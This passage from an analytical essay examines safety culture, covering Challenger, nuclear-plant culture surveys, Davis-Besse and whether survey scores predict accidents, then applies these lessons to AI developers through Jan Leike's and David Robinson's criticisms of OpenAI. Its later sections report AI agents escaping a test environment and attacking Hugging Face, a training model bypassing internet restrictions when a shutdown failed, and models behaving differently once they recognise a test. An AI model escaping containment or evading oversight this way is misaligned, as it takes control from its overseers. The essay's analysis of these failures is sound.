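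The sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster is a fuller example. The space shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed after an unusually cold night. Engineers had discussed the danger of the cold in a teleconference before the launch. The presidential commission found many broken rules at NASA and accused it of letting cost and schedule override safety. Vaughan's 1996 book, as Reiman and Rollenhagen summarise it, gives a different account. She examined decisions going back to 1977 and found that people had largely followed the rules. They had gradually come to accept small departures from what they expected of the equipment, and each one made the next easier to accept, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". Her explanation is thoroughly cultural, but it could be proved wrong, because it rests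 on years of decisions made before the accident and contradicts the official account.

The possibility of being wrong is the best protection against the charge. The explanations discussed so far differ a great deal in this respect:

| Explanation | Evidence apart from the accident | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl: designers did not give a known fault the attention it deserved | Staff at another plant discovered the control rods' effect in 1983 | Proof that the designers had acted on the discovery |
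| Challenger: engineers came to accept growing departures from the expected | Decisions from 1977 to 1985 | Proof that they knowingly traded safety for the schedule |
| Washington subway: managers tolerated malfunctions | A near-collision about five years earlier; repeated failed repairs | An order to slow trains near the faulty circuit |
| Flight 2574: lapses were the accepted way of working | Two unrelated lapses on the same aircraft | Complete handover records from other nights |
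| Fukushima: Japanese obedience and groupism | General beliefs about a nation | A Japanese plant that prepared well, such as Onagawa |

Comparisons help rule out other common causes. If Lauber was right, an airline that grew just as fast but enforced its procedures should have had fewer missed handovers, whereas if growth was to blame, it should have had about as many. Investigators of a single accident seldom have time for such comparisons, which is a reason to state cultural conclusions cautiously.

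Rollenhagen's worry about bad design also has less force when investigators establish what the machine did, whether a different design would have prevented the accident and who knew about the fault before they consider culture. If INSAG had been able to do this in 1986, it would have learned about the control rods before it wrote about the operators' attitudes.

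## How safety culture is measured, and whether the scores predict accidents

Nuclear companies and regulators have devised several ways to assess a company's safety culture, and an assessment made before an accident can give investigators the independent evidence they need. Assessors infer the culture from visible evidence, such as questionnaire answers or an inspector's notes. The inference may be wrong, and people who know about the assessment can make that evidence look better without changing the culture.

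### INSAG's questions

In the appendix to the IAEA's 1991 report on safety culture, INSAG listed more than 140 questions. Most concern the company that runs a plant, but governments, regulators, researchers and designers have their own sections. An assessor can answer some of the questions from the files, such as whether the company has a safety policy and whether its backlog of temporary modifications is growing. Others require a conversation, and the answers are hard to fake because a good one needs an example. These include whether maintenance staff can list recent violations of the plant's operating limits and explain how they happened, what an operator would do if a step in a written procedure looked like a mistake, and whether anyone's attitude to safety has ever decided a promotion.

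INSAG provided no scoring for its list. It wanted to make organisations think and said that the list was not a yes/no checklist. Users therefore have to form the overall judgement themselves, which makes it hard to compare two plants and allows an organisation to be lenient with itself. For example, a manager who holds a monthly safety meeting at which nobody speaks can truthfully report that the meetings take place.

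### Questionnaires

Questionnaires make it easier to compare sites. Staff rate how far they agree with a set of statements, and researchers average the ratings for each site. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, used a questionnaire at almost every nuclear plant in the United States, with statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". Strictly, the results describe safety climate, but many researchers call it safety culture, and Reiman and Rollenhagen note that the two are often not clearly distinguished in practice.

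Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), commissioned a safety culture questionnaire from Alliance Manchester Business School. *Development of a safety culture model and measure* (Shaw, 2023) describes how the researchers built it. They took topics from existing models and interviews with experts, then wrote statements after talking to staff at eight organisations. To check that the statements were clear and relevant, they had workers think aloud while reading them. The full version has 60 statements on 15 topics. Each participating organisation received a report comparing its scores with the industry average.

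In the main trial, 3,480 people at 15 organisations responded. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave their line managers an average of 4.28 for practising what they preached about safety, and their senior leaders 3.40. Shaw attributes the generally high scores to the industry's high standards, but they may also reflect a tendency to answer favourably. The gap between line managers and senior leaders is more informative, because that tendency should raise both scores.

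People seem to judge themselves more kindly than they judge their employer. In the American survey, scores on statements about respondents' own responsibility for safety averaged 6.54 out of 7 and varied little from person to person. These scores had almost no relation to most measures of plant performance.

A company can also raise its score by running the survey just after a safety campaign, leaving out contractors, or tying bonuses to the result, which gives everyone a reason to answer favourably. Surveying more managers can raise the score too. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture*, a paper on US nuclear organisations, reports that managers almost always view the culture more positively than the people who do the work. An average over the whole site hides this gap.

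### Interviews and observation

Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, and observers can see whether people do what they say. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used both methods at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio that had to satisfy the NRC about its safety culture before it could restart after a long shutdown. According to the inspection report (NRC, 2004), inspectors interviewed 39 randomly selected staff from all departments and 20 supervisors and managers. They also watched shift handovers, morning meetings and the sessions in which managers told staff the results of a survey. The inspectors chose the interviewees, so the company could not offer only its most reliable employees.

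The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, also made its own assessment. Managers, supervisors and others from all 21 groups on the site met for two to four days at a time and rated a long list of attributes on a colour scale from red to green. They then combined the results into ratings for company policy, plant management and individuals.

At first the company took a simple average of the ratings. The inspectors objected that this could hide a serious problem among minor ones and lead to a mistaken recommendation to restart the plant. For example, if red counts as 1 and green as 4, fifteen greens and one red average 3.8, which rounds to green, even if the red is for ignoring leaks from the reactor. The company then replaced the average with a discussion of each rating. This fixed the problem with averaging, but it left the judgement to managers whose plant could not restart until the ratings were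 good enough.

### Trait lists and maturity ladders

Assessors can also start from an agreed list of what a good safety culture looks like. In 2004 the US nuclear industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), published eight principles, including "Trust permeates the organization" and "Decision-making reflects safety first". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has compared them with its own list of components. In 2011 the NRC issued a policy statement listing nine traits of a positive safety culture. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, complained in *NRC and Safety Culture* (2014) that the NRC had called a positive safety culture important without requiring plants to have one.

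Measuring safety culture against a list of traits requires evidence of those traits. The nuclear industry's guideline *Fostering a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* makes a site's own leaders mainly responsible for assessing this evidence. They use records the plant already has, including its log of problems and repairs, audits, inspection reports and employees' concerns.

NRC inspectors did something similar with their own findings, under the rules that Morrow and colleagues describe. If an inspector found that someone had done maintenance without an approved work order, the inspector could tag the finding with the wider weakness that had contributed most to it, such as poor control of work. If four findings in 12 months had the same tag, the NRC considered whether the plant was doing enough about that weakness. This gave a plant's managers a reason to argue about tags, because six findings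 split equally between two tags would not reach the threshold for either.

Maturity ladders rank safety cultures from least to most mature. The psychologist Patrick Hudson's ladder, which is popular in the oil and gas industry, runs from pathological through reactive, calculative and proactive to generative. At the bottom, people mainly want to avoid getting caught. In the middle, they rely on systems and statistics, and at the top they treat safety as part of all their work. Staff or assessors read a description of each level and choose the one that fits best.

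Ladders are easy to understand and can start useful arguments, for example when managers choose "proactive" and their technicians choose "reactive". However, anyone reading the descriptions can see which answer is best. A ladder also implies that every organisation improves along the same path, but a plant may have excellent operators and a neglected maintenance department.

### Warning flags for inspectors

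ONR also has a method that does not depend on a survey. Its inspectors are often on site for other reasons and notice things too small to report, such as missing protective equipment or an untidy storage area. They now record these observations under nine "warning flags", including complacency, compromised decision-making, poorly managed change and missed learning (Sugden, 2024, *Using Cultural “Warning Flags” within the Office for Nuclear Regulation*). Each flag has a positive version for recording good practice.

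In a trial, about 20 inspectors covering two licensees' sites recorded around 30 observations a month. After six months, five of them printed the observations on sticky notes and placed each one under a flag on the wall. They looked for patterns, moved notes around to test or strengthen a hunch, and wrote a summary. ONR used the results when deciding how closely to supervise the sites and what to inspect next.

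A site would find it hard to put on a show for a year of visits by 20 inspectors who have come to look at something else. Sorting their notes under the flags is the weaker part of the method, because inspectors who already suspect complacency can easily find notes that seem to confirm it. When ONR circulated a draft of its guidance, the comments mentioned bias and questioned whether inspectors had the right skills. Some flags also had no notes, either because the sites had no such problems or because nobody had looked for them. The inspectors therefore questioned both the flags and their own inspections.

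### What the scores predict

Morrow and colleagues carried out the most direct test in the nuclear industry. Two of them worked for the NRC and one for INPO, which owned the survey data. In the summer of 2010 they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to answer the questionnaire. They received 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, 97 per cent of operating US plants. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

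The results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. In 2010 the average site had 1.05 unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1.27. The correlation between shutdowns and the survey score was −0.37, so sites with better scores tended to have fewer shutdowns. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation between sites that the score statistically accounts for, which is about 14 per cent. Using the score to predict a site's shutdowns, instead of assuming the average, would reduce the typical error from 1.27 to about 1.18.

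That might help a regulator decide which of 63 sites to visit first, but it is far too little evidence to judge any one of them safe or unsafe.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The overall score had a statistically significant correlation with six of the 11 measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, and all 13 correlations were in the expected direction. Chance alone would produce about one significant correlation in 22 tests. The individual correlations are imprecise, though. The correlation with shutdowns in 2011 was −0.27, but with only 63 sites, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.49 to −0.02.

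Morrow and colleagues also divided the score into nine parts, such as training quality and questioning attitude. Together these accounted for 23 to 52 per cent of the variation in almost all the 2010 measures. Those figures are too high, because nine columns of random numbers would account for about 15 per cent of the variation among 63 sites. The usual correction for this lowers the share of variation explained for shutdowns from 24 to 12 per cent in 2010 and from 20 to 6 per cent in 2011.

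It is also unclear how far the 2011 results count as prediction. A site that had trouble in 2010 may well have had trouble again in 2011, and its staff knew about the 2010 trouble when they answered the survey. Testing whether the survey gave any warning beyond the 2010 record would require comparing sites with the same record but different scores, which Morrow and colleagues did not do. They call their findings exploratory and say that they cannot establish cause.

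Most of the evidence from outside the nuclear industry concerns injuries at work. The table shows Morrow and colleagues' results alongside those they quote from three meta-analyses, which pool many earlier studies. Negative figures mean that better scores went with fewer accidents.

| Comparison | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear sites: unplanned shutdowns, same year | −0.37 | 14% |
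| US nuclear sites: unplanned shutdowns, next year | −0.27 | 7% |
| US nuclear sites: workplace accidents, same year | 0.01 | 0% |
| US nuclear sites: workplace accidents, next year | −0.25 (not significant) | 6% |
| Christian and colleagues (2009): safety outcomes, 6 studies | −0.39 | 15% |
| Beus and colleagues (2010): injury rates, 11 studies | −0.24 | 6% |
| Clarke (2006): earlier accidents, 25 studies | −0.22 | 5% |
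| Clarke (2006): later accidents, 6 studies | −0.35 | 12% |

The meta-analysts adjusted the correlations upwards to estimate their size without measurement error, so scores from an actual questionnaire will correlate somewhat less strongly with injuries. The results are fairly consistent and show a real but modest relation between safety climate and injuries.

### Why prediction is hard to test

The worst accidents are too rare to compare statistically with safety culture scores. If each of 63 nuclear sites had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident every year, the first accident would take about 160 years on average. If the 31 sites with the lowest scores were ten times as dangerous as the others, the wait would still be about 30 years, and one accident would prove little. Morrow and colleagues therefore used more frequent events, assuming that these share some causes with severe accidents.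 Even moderately rare events are difficult to study. In a 2003 study that Morrow and colleagues discuss, Mearns and colleagues compared climate scores with accident rates on 13 offshore oil and gas installations. The correlations were in the expected direction, but there were too few installations to rule out chance.

Studies also often ask the same people about both the culture and the outcome. Someone in a good mood may rate the company's safety highly and also claim to follow every procedure. This probably partly explains why, in the meta-analyses, safety climate correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with how safely people said they behaved, but only at 0.22 to 0.39 with accidents and injuries.

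The British questionnaire's scores predicted how staff rated their organisation's safety performance, which is not surprising. The researchers then asked ONR's inspectors to rate the organisations independently. Organisations that the inspectors placed in the top group scored significantly higher than those in the bottom group on all six of the questionnaire's main dimensions, but significantly higher than those in the middle group on only three: senior leadership, accountability and reporting. The comparison with inspectors' ratings is better evidence, although inspectors and staff may both have relied on an organisation's reputation.

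Accidents also change how staff answer safety surveys. Staff may think less of management after a colleague is injured, which would produce a correlation even if the earlier culture played no part in the injury. Managers may instead respond with a vigorous safety campaign that raises scores and hides a real relation. Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted injuries. Clarke, by contrast, found a stronger relation with accidents after the survey than with accidents before it, but only six studies measured later accidents.

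Neal and Griffin (2006) followed groups of workers for five years, which better separates cause from effect. As Morrow and colleagues summarise the study, a better climate led to more motivation and then to safer behaviour, and safer behaviour predicted fewer accidents the next year. Climate did not directly predict the next year's accidents. Neal and Griffin argue that climate is too many steps removed from accidents for its effect to be visible. That is plausible, but it makes a climate survey a weak warning of accidents even if the theory is correct.

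### Davis-Besse

The corrosion at Davis-Besse is a different kind of test, because the danger was serious and there are detailed records of what the NRC knew beforehand. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, investigated the case in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

The reactor's fuel sits in a steel vessel filled with water that contains boric acid. Tubes pass through the vessel's head, a steel cap 6 inches thick. Some of these tubes had cracked, and acid leaked out and ate into the head for several years. FirstEnergy shut the plant down for inspection in February 2002 and found three cracked tubes. In March it discovered a hole in the head the size of a pineapple. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding back the reactor's water there. The lining was not designed for this and had begun to bulge and crack. If it had broken and the backup systems had then failed,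 the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

In April 2000, the NRC introduced a new system that gave inspection results and figures reported by the company a colour: green for acceptable, then white, yellow and red. Davis-Besse received only green ratings before the discovery. The NRC had also considered the company a good performer under the previous system, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. According to Lochbaum in *Rapid Regulator Response* (2016), the NRC announced that Davis-Besse was among the country's top performers on the same day in April 2002 that it reported on the corrosion.

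One of the company's figures was the amount of water leaking from the reactor's cooling system. The limit for leaks of unknown origin was 1 gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the leak that caused the hole was about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. The indicator stayed green because the leak was far too small for it to detect.

There were other signs, and the NRC's inspectors knew about most of them:

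- Unidentified leakage had been about 0.06 gallons a minute or less until 1998. After repairs to a faulty valve in 1999, it was still between 0.15 and 0.25.
- Coolers for the air around the reactor had seldom needed cleaning before 1998. Between late 1998 and May 2001, staff had to clean acid deposits off them 28 times.
- Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month. From 1998 they clogged hundreds of times, and some contained particles of rust.
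- A company official said that he had shown one of the NRC's two resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel head in 2000. The inspector did not remember them but said he would not have thought them significant.

FirstEnergy made cleaning the coolers a routine job. NRC inspectors mentioned the rust in their 1999 reports but called it a distraction for plant staff. From 2000, the rules kept minor matters out of inspection reports, so the reports stopped mentioning these signs.

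GAO pointed out that neither the NRC's inspections nor its indicators directly assessed culture at the time, so the case cannot show that culture surveys would have failed. In a review of safety culture for the NRC's advisory committee in January 2002, just before the shutdown, J. N. Sorensen called for researchers to establish a link between safety culture and safe operation.

The Davis-Besse case raises a problem for later research. One of Morrow and colleagues' measures of performance was how closely the NRC was supervising a site, which depended on the same kind of ratings that were green at Davis-Besse. A survey that predicted those ratings perfectly would have found nothing wrong at the plant.

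Other methods might have done better. One of INSAG's questions is about steam and oil leaks and the tidiness of records, and an assessor who asked it at Davis-Besse would have heard about the coolers. Sugden cites the case as a reason for ONR's warning flags, which preserve the kind of minor observation that the NRC's reports left out. Inspectors sorting these observations could have noticed that managers had been cleaning up after a fault for years without finding its source. That would have been a good reason to send a specialist, even if they had not guessed that the vessel head was corroding.

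Warning signs are easy to recognise once the outcome is known. GAO and the NRC found plenty of evidence afterwards that the company had put production first. For instance, it had delayed for over a decade, mainly because of cost, a modification that would have made the vessel head easier to inspect. Nobody has counted how many other plants had similar delays and recurring leaks but no hole in the reactor, so we cannot tell from this case how often such signs would be false alarms.

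FirstEnergy surveyed its staff in March and November 2003, and several important departments answered some questions more negatively the second time. The NRC would not approve the company's work on management and culture until it understood why. The scores alone could not show whether morale had fallen during the long shutdown, the culture had deteriorated, or staff had become more willing to say what they thought. In March 2004 the NRC allowed the plant to restart, on condition that an independent assessor examine its safety culture every year for five years.

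### Injuries and disasters

The research on injuries offers limited reassurance about explosions and meltdowns, because the organisations that prevent falls and cuts may not be the ones that prevent major accidents. Reiman and Rollenhagen treat this as an open question. Workers can usually see what might make them fall, but most of them may never come near the hidden weaknesses that lead to what Reason calls organisational accidents. For example, a company can greatly reduce its injuries with handrails and reminders while corrosion in its reactor vessel goes untreated.

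Morrow and colleagues found that, in 2010, the survey score was moderately related to unplanned shutdowns but not to accidents among staff. This suggests that a score can be related to the safety of the reactor without being related to the safety of staff. Unplanned shutdowns are more closely tied to the risk of a disaster than minor injuries are, because they often begin with something unexpected in the reactor or its equipment. But a shutdown is still far from a disaster, since it usually means that the protection worked.

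BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005, is the standard example of the danger of confusing injury rates with the risk of major accidents. An independent panel concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates at its five US refineries for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. The panel also found that BP had tolerated serious departures from safe practice at all five.

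There is fair evidence that safety climate scores are modestly related to everyday injuries, and some evidence that they are similarly related to operating problems at nuclear plants. It is unknown whether they predict disasters. There is good reason to investigate a poor score, but a good score is weak evidence that an organisation is safe, especially if it knows less about its hazards than it thinks.

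### Surveys at AI developers

No frontier AI developer appears to have published a safety-culture survey of its staff. Outside groups score the companies' published documents, but those scores do not measure what employees think.

Nuclear regulators have been more open about their own culture. ONR commissioned an independent assessment of its culture and published it in 2023. The NRC also surveys its staff. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC*, only 61 per cent of employees in one survey thought that people could tell the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal.

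An AI developer that wanted to do the same could not test its scores in the way Morrow and colleagues did, because there are not many more frontier AI developers than the thirteen oil installations that were too few for Mearns and colleagues. It would be more practical to compare teams within a company, or the same team over several years. For the survey to be of much use to outsiders, someone independent would have to run it, and the company would have to publish the questions, the response rate and separate results for managers and staff. The company would also have to decide in advance which later events to compare the scores with, such as safety tests that it skipped or shortened to meet a release date.

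## How the term reached AI and what it is used to explain there

Without published surveys, outsiders learn about safety culture at frontier AI developers mostly from former employees. Two former OpenAI employees have publicly criticized the company's safety culture. Jan Leike did so in 2024 to argue that the company had its priorities wrong. In 2026 David Robinson used safety culture to explain why the company kept losing control of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own by running programs and using the internet.

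### From advice to accusation

Safety culture entered discussions of AI largely as a recommendation. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside listed organisational failure as one of four sources of catastrophe, along with malicious use, AI systems that escape control, and races between developers. They discussed Challenger and Chernobyl, and recommended a safety culture and several overlapping layers of defence. They also noted that those accidents happened even though people understand rockets and reactors much better than AI. David Manheim wrote more about the obstacles in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023): researchers disagreed about which risks to put first, the field had no standard safety practices, and cultures are hard to change.

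Jan Leike criticized OpenAI's safety culture when he resigned in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever had led the company's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its "core priorities" for some time, according to posts collected in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024).

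Leike came close to saying outright that OpenAI did not meet INSAG's definition, under which safety is the overriding priority. He was not explaining an accident, so he did not have to infer the culture from the disaster. Part of what he said could also be checked. OpenAI had promised his team 20 per cent of its computing power, and Fortune later reported that the team never got it. That is decent evidence of what the company did when safety research and product work needed the same chips, but weaker evidence of how carefully staff tested and ran existing models, which is what Robinson wrote about.

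### Robinson's essay

Robinson resigned after three and a half years at OpenAI and explained why in *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, a short essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had led the company's work on safety transparency, overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, and led the drafting of OpenAI's current frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

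Some newspapers called David Robinson an engineer or the leader of OpenAI's Safety Systems team. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* also calls him the team's leader, but it lists Johannes Heidecke as the team's head and describes Robinson's career as one in philosophy, law and technology policy. Robinson oversaw 12 safety reports, so he should know how much time the company allowed for them and how it treated awkward results. Given his background, he is less well placed to explain why a particular control failed.

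Robinson's argument starts from what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, sees what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. He thought that this method practically guarantees occasional failures. A week later he told NPR that it had worked well for chatbots (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). But as the models become more capable, their failures can do more damage, and eventually a failure may be impossible to undo.

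Robinson cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano had written that fast-growing AI capabilities created a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If so, Robinson wrote, "the time for trial and error is over". He asked for "something much closer to perfection the first time", in a passage quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

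He agreed with other departing staff that developers were not careful enough, but he wanted to look "deeper than specific rules or new laws", as Financial Express quotes him, and talk about culture. He argued that the humility a dangerous technology requires does not come naturally to people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that their approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wrote that his colleagues were smart, worked hard and tried to make good choices, but that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next.

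Robinson asked for two changes, one of which was for developers to use the safety expertise of other fields. He wanted them to work as a nuclear plant or a busy airport does, with "careful, time-consuming planning" and redundancy, so that a second safeguard works when the first one fails. He gave NPR the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box, but whose mistake is caught by other checks. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the essay, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of safety in aviation or nuclear power, or of risk control in finance.

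The other change Robinson wanted was new science before anyone built significantly more capable systems. He wrote that the industry had not even properly defined alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values. He added that models were getting better at recognising tests and might behave differently outside them. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* also reports this point.

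The rest of the essay is about values. Robinson wrote that Silicon Valley lacks wisdom about "what it means to care for people". He objected to a future that some enthusiasts consider good, in which superintelligent machines regard New York or Chicago much as people regard an anthill. He concluded that developers would have to remember how to treat people well before they could teach such machines to do it.

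An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

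The reply is about controls and hardly mentions culture. Its first claim is hard to accept as a description of the previous few months, since OpenAI's models had plainly gone beyond what the company could manage, though it may fairly describe what the company was trying to do. The claim about pausing has some support, because OpenAI had cancelled the launch of a model that week after it failed safety tests.

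Many readers were more interested in Robinson's motives. 爱范儿 describes a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News in which most commenters doubted him, often because OpenAI's staff make money from their shares. A defender replied that people without money cannot afford to speak. Robinson's wealth might be a reason to check his claims about the company's atmosphere, but it does not affect whether the company's controls had backups.

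### What the companies disclosed

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, running on an unreleased model, got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר* puts the number of agents in the thousands. According to 爱范儿, nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening.

OpenAI then strengthened its controls, but later reported that they had failed again. A model in training had bypassed a restriction on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down, although it was designed to. Anthropic also disclosed a lapse, which it blamed on a configuration error that had switched off some of its safeguards.

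The immediate causes were therefore a restriction that did not hold, an automatic shutdown that did not work and a wrong setting. They are the equivalent of the missing screws on flight 2574. They do not explain why one wrong setting was enough to remove the protection, or why OpenAI relied on a shutdown that did not work. Robinson addressed these questions in his diagnosis, calling such failures "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate".

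The timing does not help him, because a residual category would start at the same point. The phrase "speed and flexibility" does help him, because it describes a way of working, which leaves records.

### Engineering claims and cultural claims

Robinson ran several kinds of claim together under the heading of culture. They need different evidence.

| Robinson's claim | Kind of claim | What would test it |
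|---|---|---|
| One human error can defeat the safeguards | Engineering | Switching off one control at a time in a drill and seeing whether another takes over |
| Nobody can yet make sure that a model chooses safely when unobserved | Scientific | A method that predicts a model's behaviour outside tests |
| The company lacks people from high-hazard industries | Staffing | Personnel records |
| Staff work too fast and too flexibly | Shared practice | Logs of who changed a safeguard, and whether a second person approved it |
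| The company assumes it can fix problems as they arise | Shared belief | Whether known weaknesses delayed any test or launch before July |
| Silicon Valley does not understand what caring for people means | Moral | Hard to say |

The engineering claims are the best supported. Anthropic's own explanation closely fits Robinson's example of the tired mechanic, since someone got a setting wrong and apparently nothing else caught the mistake in time. OpenAI's second incident fits only partly, because the alarm worked but the shutdown did not. None of this needs the word "culture", and much of the case would be just as strong without it, as with John Lauber's dissent on flight 2574.

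The cultural claims do predict that if OpenAI habitually relies on safeguards that nobody has tried to break, another safeguard should fail soon after one is repaired. If the problem was only one faulty control, the repair should solve it. Another safeguard did fail soon after a repair between July and October, which is the strongest evidence for Robinson's argument. Repeated repairs to the same track circuit gave investigators a similar reason to suspect a cultural problem at the Washington transit authority.

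Alternatively, containing a capable agent may be so difficult that even a cautious company would fail several times. One way to distinguish the two explanations is by how easily the company could have prevented each failure. A safeguard that fails because nobody tested it beforehand is much stronger evidence of a poor safety culture than an agent finding a flaw that no specialist knew about. A company can test an automatic shutdown on a harmless program before depending on it, and it can require a second person to confirm a change to an important setting. By this standard, OpenAI's failed shutdown and Anthropic's wrong setting look more like organisational failures than the July escape does.

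Even that judgement needs care, because a large computing system has an enormous number of settings, and checking any one of them looks like a small task only after it has caused trouble. It would help to know whether OpenAI had ever tested the shutdown, whether the test had worked, and whether anyone had asked for more time. If an engineer had requested a test and a manager had postponed it until after a launch, that would be far better evidence than the failure itself. It would meet the conditions for a substantive cultural explanation, because it would predate the accident and show how a shared practice had disabled a safeguard.

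Robinson stressed the pace of launches more than any other mechanism, but his argument about it has a gap. Iterative deployment is a policy about public releases, whereas both of OpenAI's incidents involved models the public did not have, one unreleased and the other still in training. OpenAI could have delayed releasing either model by another year and still had the same accident on its own computers. A delay might even give staff more time to experiment with a model internally.

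Robinson could answer in two ways. The first is that staff who are always preparing the next launch have less time to build and test the systems that contain models during development. This is a claim about workload, and the company's records could confirm or refute it. The second is that people who get used to releasing something and repairing it afterwards may treat a test environment the same way. Only the second answer is about culture, since it describes a habit that spreads from one kind of work to another. It is plausible, but the incidents alone cannot establish it.

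Access is a third possible mechanism, after pace and missing redundancy. Somebody decides which tests may run, on what machines and with what connection to the internet. Investigators would want to know who made that decision, whether that person also had a deadline to meet, and whether anyone outside the team could refuse. At Chernobyl, the crew had the chief engineer's permission to disconnect the emergency cooling, but the approval did no good. If OpenAI's researchers approved their own tests, the company could quickly give that authority to someone else. If an independent reviewer approved everything without reading it, the company has a cultural problem that changing the reviewer would not solve.

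Robinson's phrase "typical of the industry" also weakens the title of his essay. If Anthropic had a comparable lapse, factors peculiar to OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation. The cause could be a culture that the companies share, but it could also be the competition between them or the difficulty of the technology. A useful comparison would be a developer that ran equally capable agents under similar conditions and kept them contained, as Onagawa is for Fukushima. A developer that ran fewer or weaker agents would have had less to contain, so it would not be a useful comparison.

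Robinson had been less certain shortly before he left. In a September social media post, which Mint quotes, he wrote that things at OpenAI were "changing significantly by the day", and that he did not know whether they were changing fast enough. That is a more modest claim than saying the culture was broken, and probably easier to defend. He also had a stake in the diagnosis, because he had helped write the Preparedness Framework, and if the problem went deeper than rules, the rules he had drafted were not to blame. He may still be right, and his work on the rules put him in a good position to see whether people acted on them.

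Nvidia, which makes most of the chips these models run on, favours a purely technical solution, according to ynet, and has launched a security platform built into hardware for confining agents. Better containment would reduce the danger whatever staff believed about safety, but people would still have to install the system, set it up correctly and leave it on when it slows down an experiment. Anthropic's safeguards were also technical, and a wrong setting turned them off.

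### When trial and error works

Robinson's case against iterative deployment does not depend on his diagnosis of the culture. A reasonable defence of the policy is that nobody can foresee in a laboratory everything that millions of users will do. Releasing a weak model early reveals problems while they are still small, so the developer can correct them before releasing a stronger one.

Iterative deployment works if dangerous failures first occur in a milder form and the developer learns enough from them to prevent the serious ones. The attack on Hugging Face could count as such a warning. It was serious, but people recovered from it, and OpenAI strengthened its controls as a result. In July nobody at the company noticed in time, but in the later incident an alarm reached the staff. A supporter of iterative deployment could fairly call that progress.

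Robinson would answer that the corrected controls failed too, and that the next model would be more capable. The disagreement is about whether a developer's control over its models improves faster than the models do. Two incidents, or even ten, cannot settle that, and finding out by experiment may lead to the irreversible loss of control that Christiano described. A supporter of the policy who believes there is even a small chance of such a loss has a strong reason to stop relying on the policy for the most capable models, but can still use it for less capable ones.

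### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Chernobyl is a closer parallel to the 2026 incidents than Robinson's picture of a smoothly run power station. Like them, it happened during a test, which the people in charge had not treated as a matter of nuclear safety. A developer that is careful with public launches but treats internal experiments as routine could make the same mistake.

The basic argument for redundancy also applies to AI developers. Their staff will keep entering wrong settings, just as people in aircraft hangars keep misplacing work cards, and a second check helps in both cases. Confidence after a run of success is another shared danger. INSAG suspected it in the staff of Unit 4, and Robinson saw it in people who had built one of the most successful companies in the world.

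Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that high-hazard industries learned these practices through disasters that killed thousands of people. Their history is therefore a poor example of getting things right the first time, but it gives AI developers a chance to copy the general lessons, such as independent checks and rehearsed emergency procedures, without having the accidents. Lessons specific to one technology, such as the danger of graphite tips on control rods, have no ready-made equivalent in AI.

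### Where it fails

The first difficulty is scientific. Physicists who knew the design of an RBMK reactor could largely calculate how it would behave, but nobody can yet do the same for a new AI model in an unfamiliar situation. Robinson concedes this by asking for new science. Until that science exists, developers can copy a nuclear plant's discipline but not its engineers' knowledge of where the limits should be.

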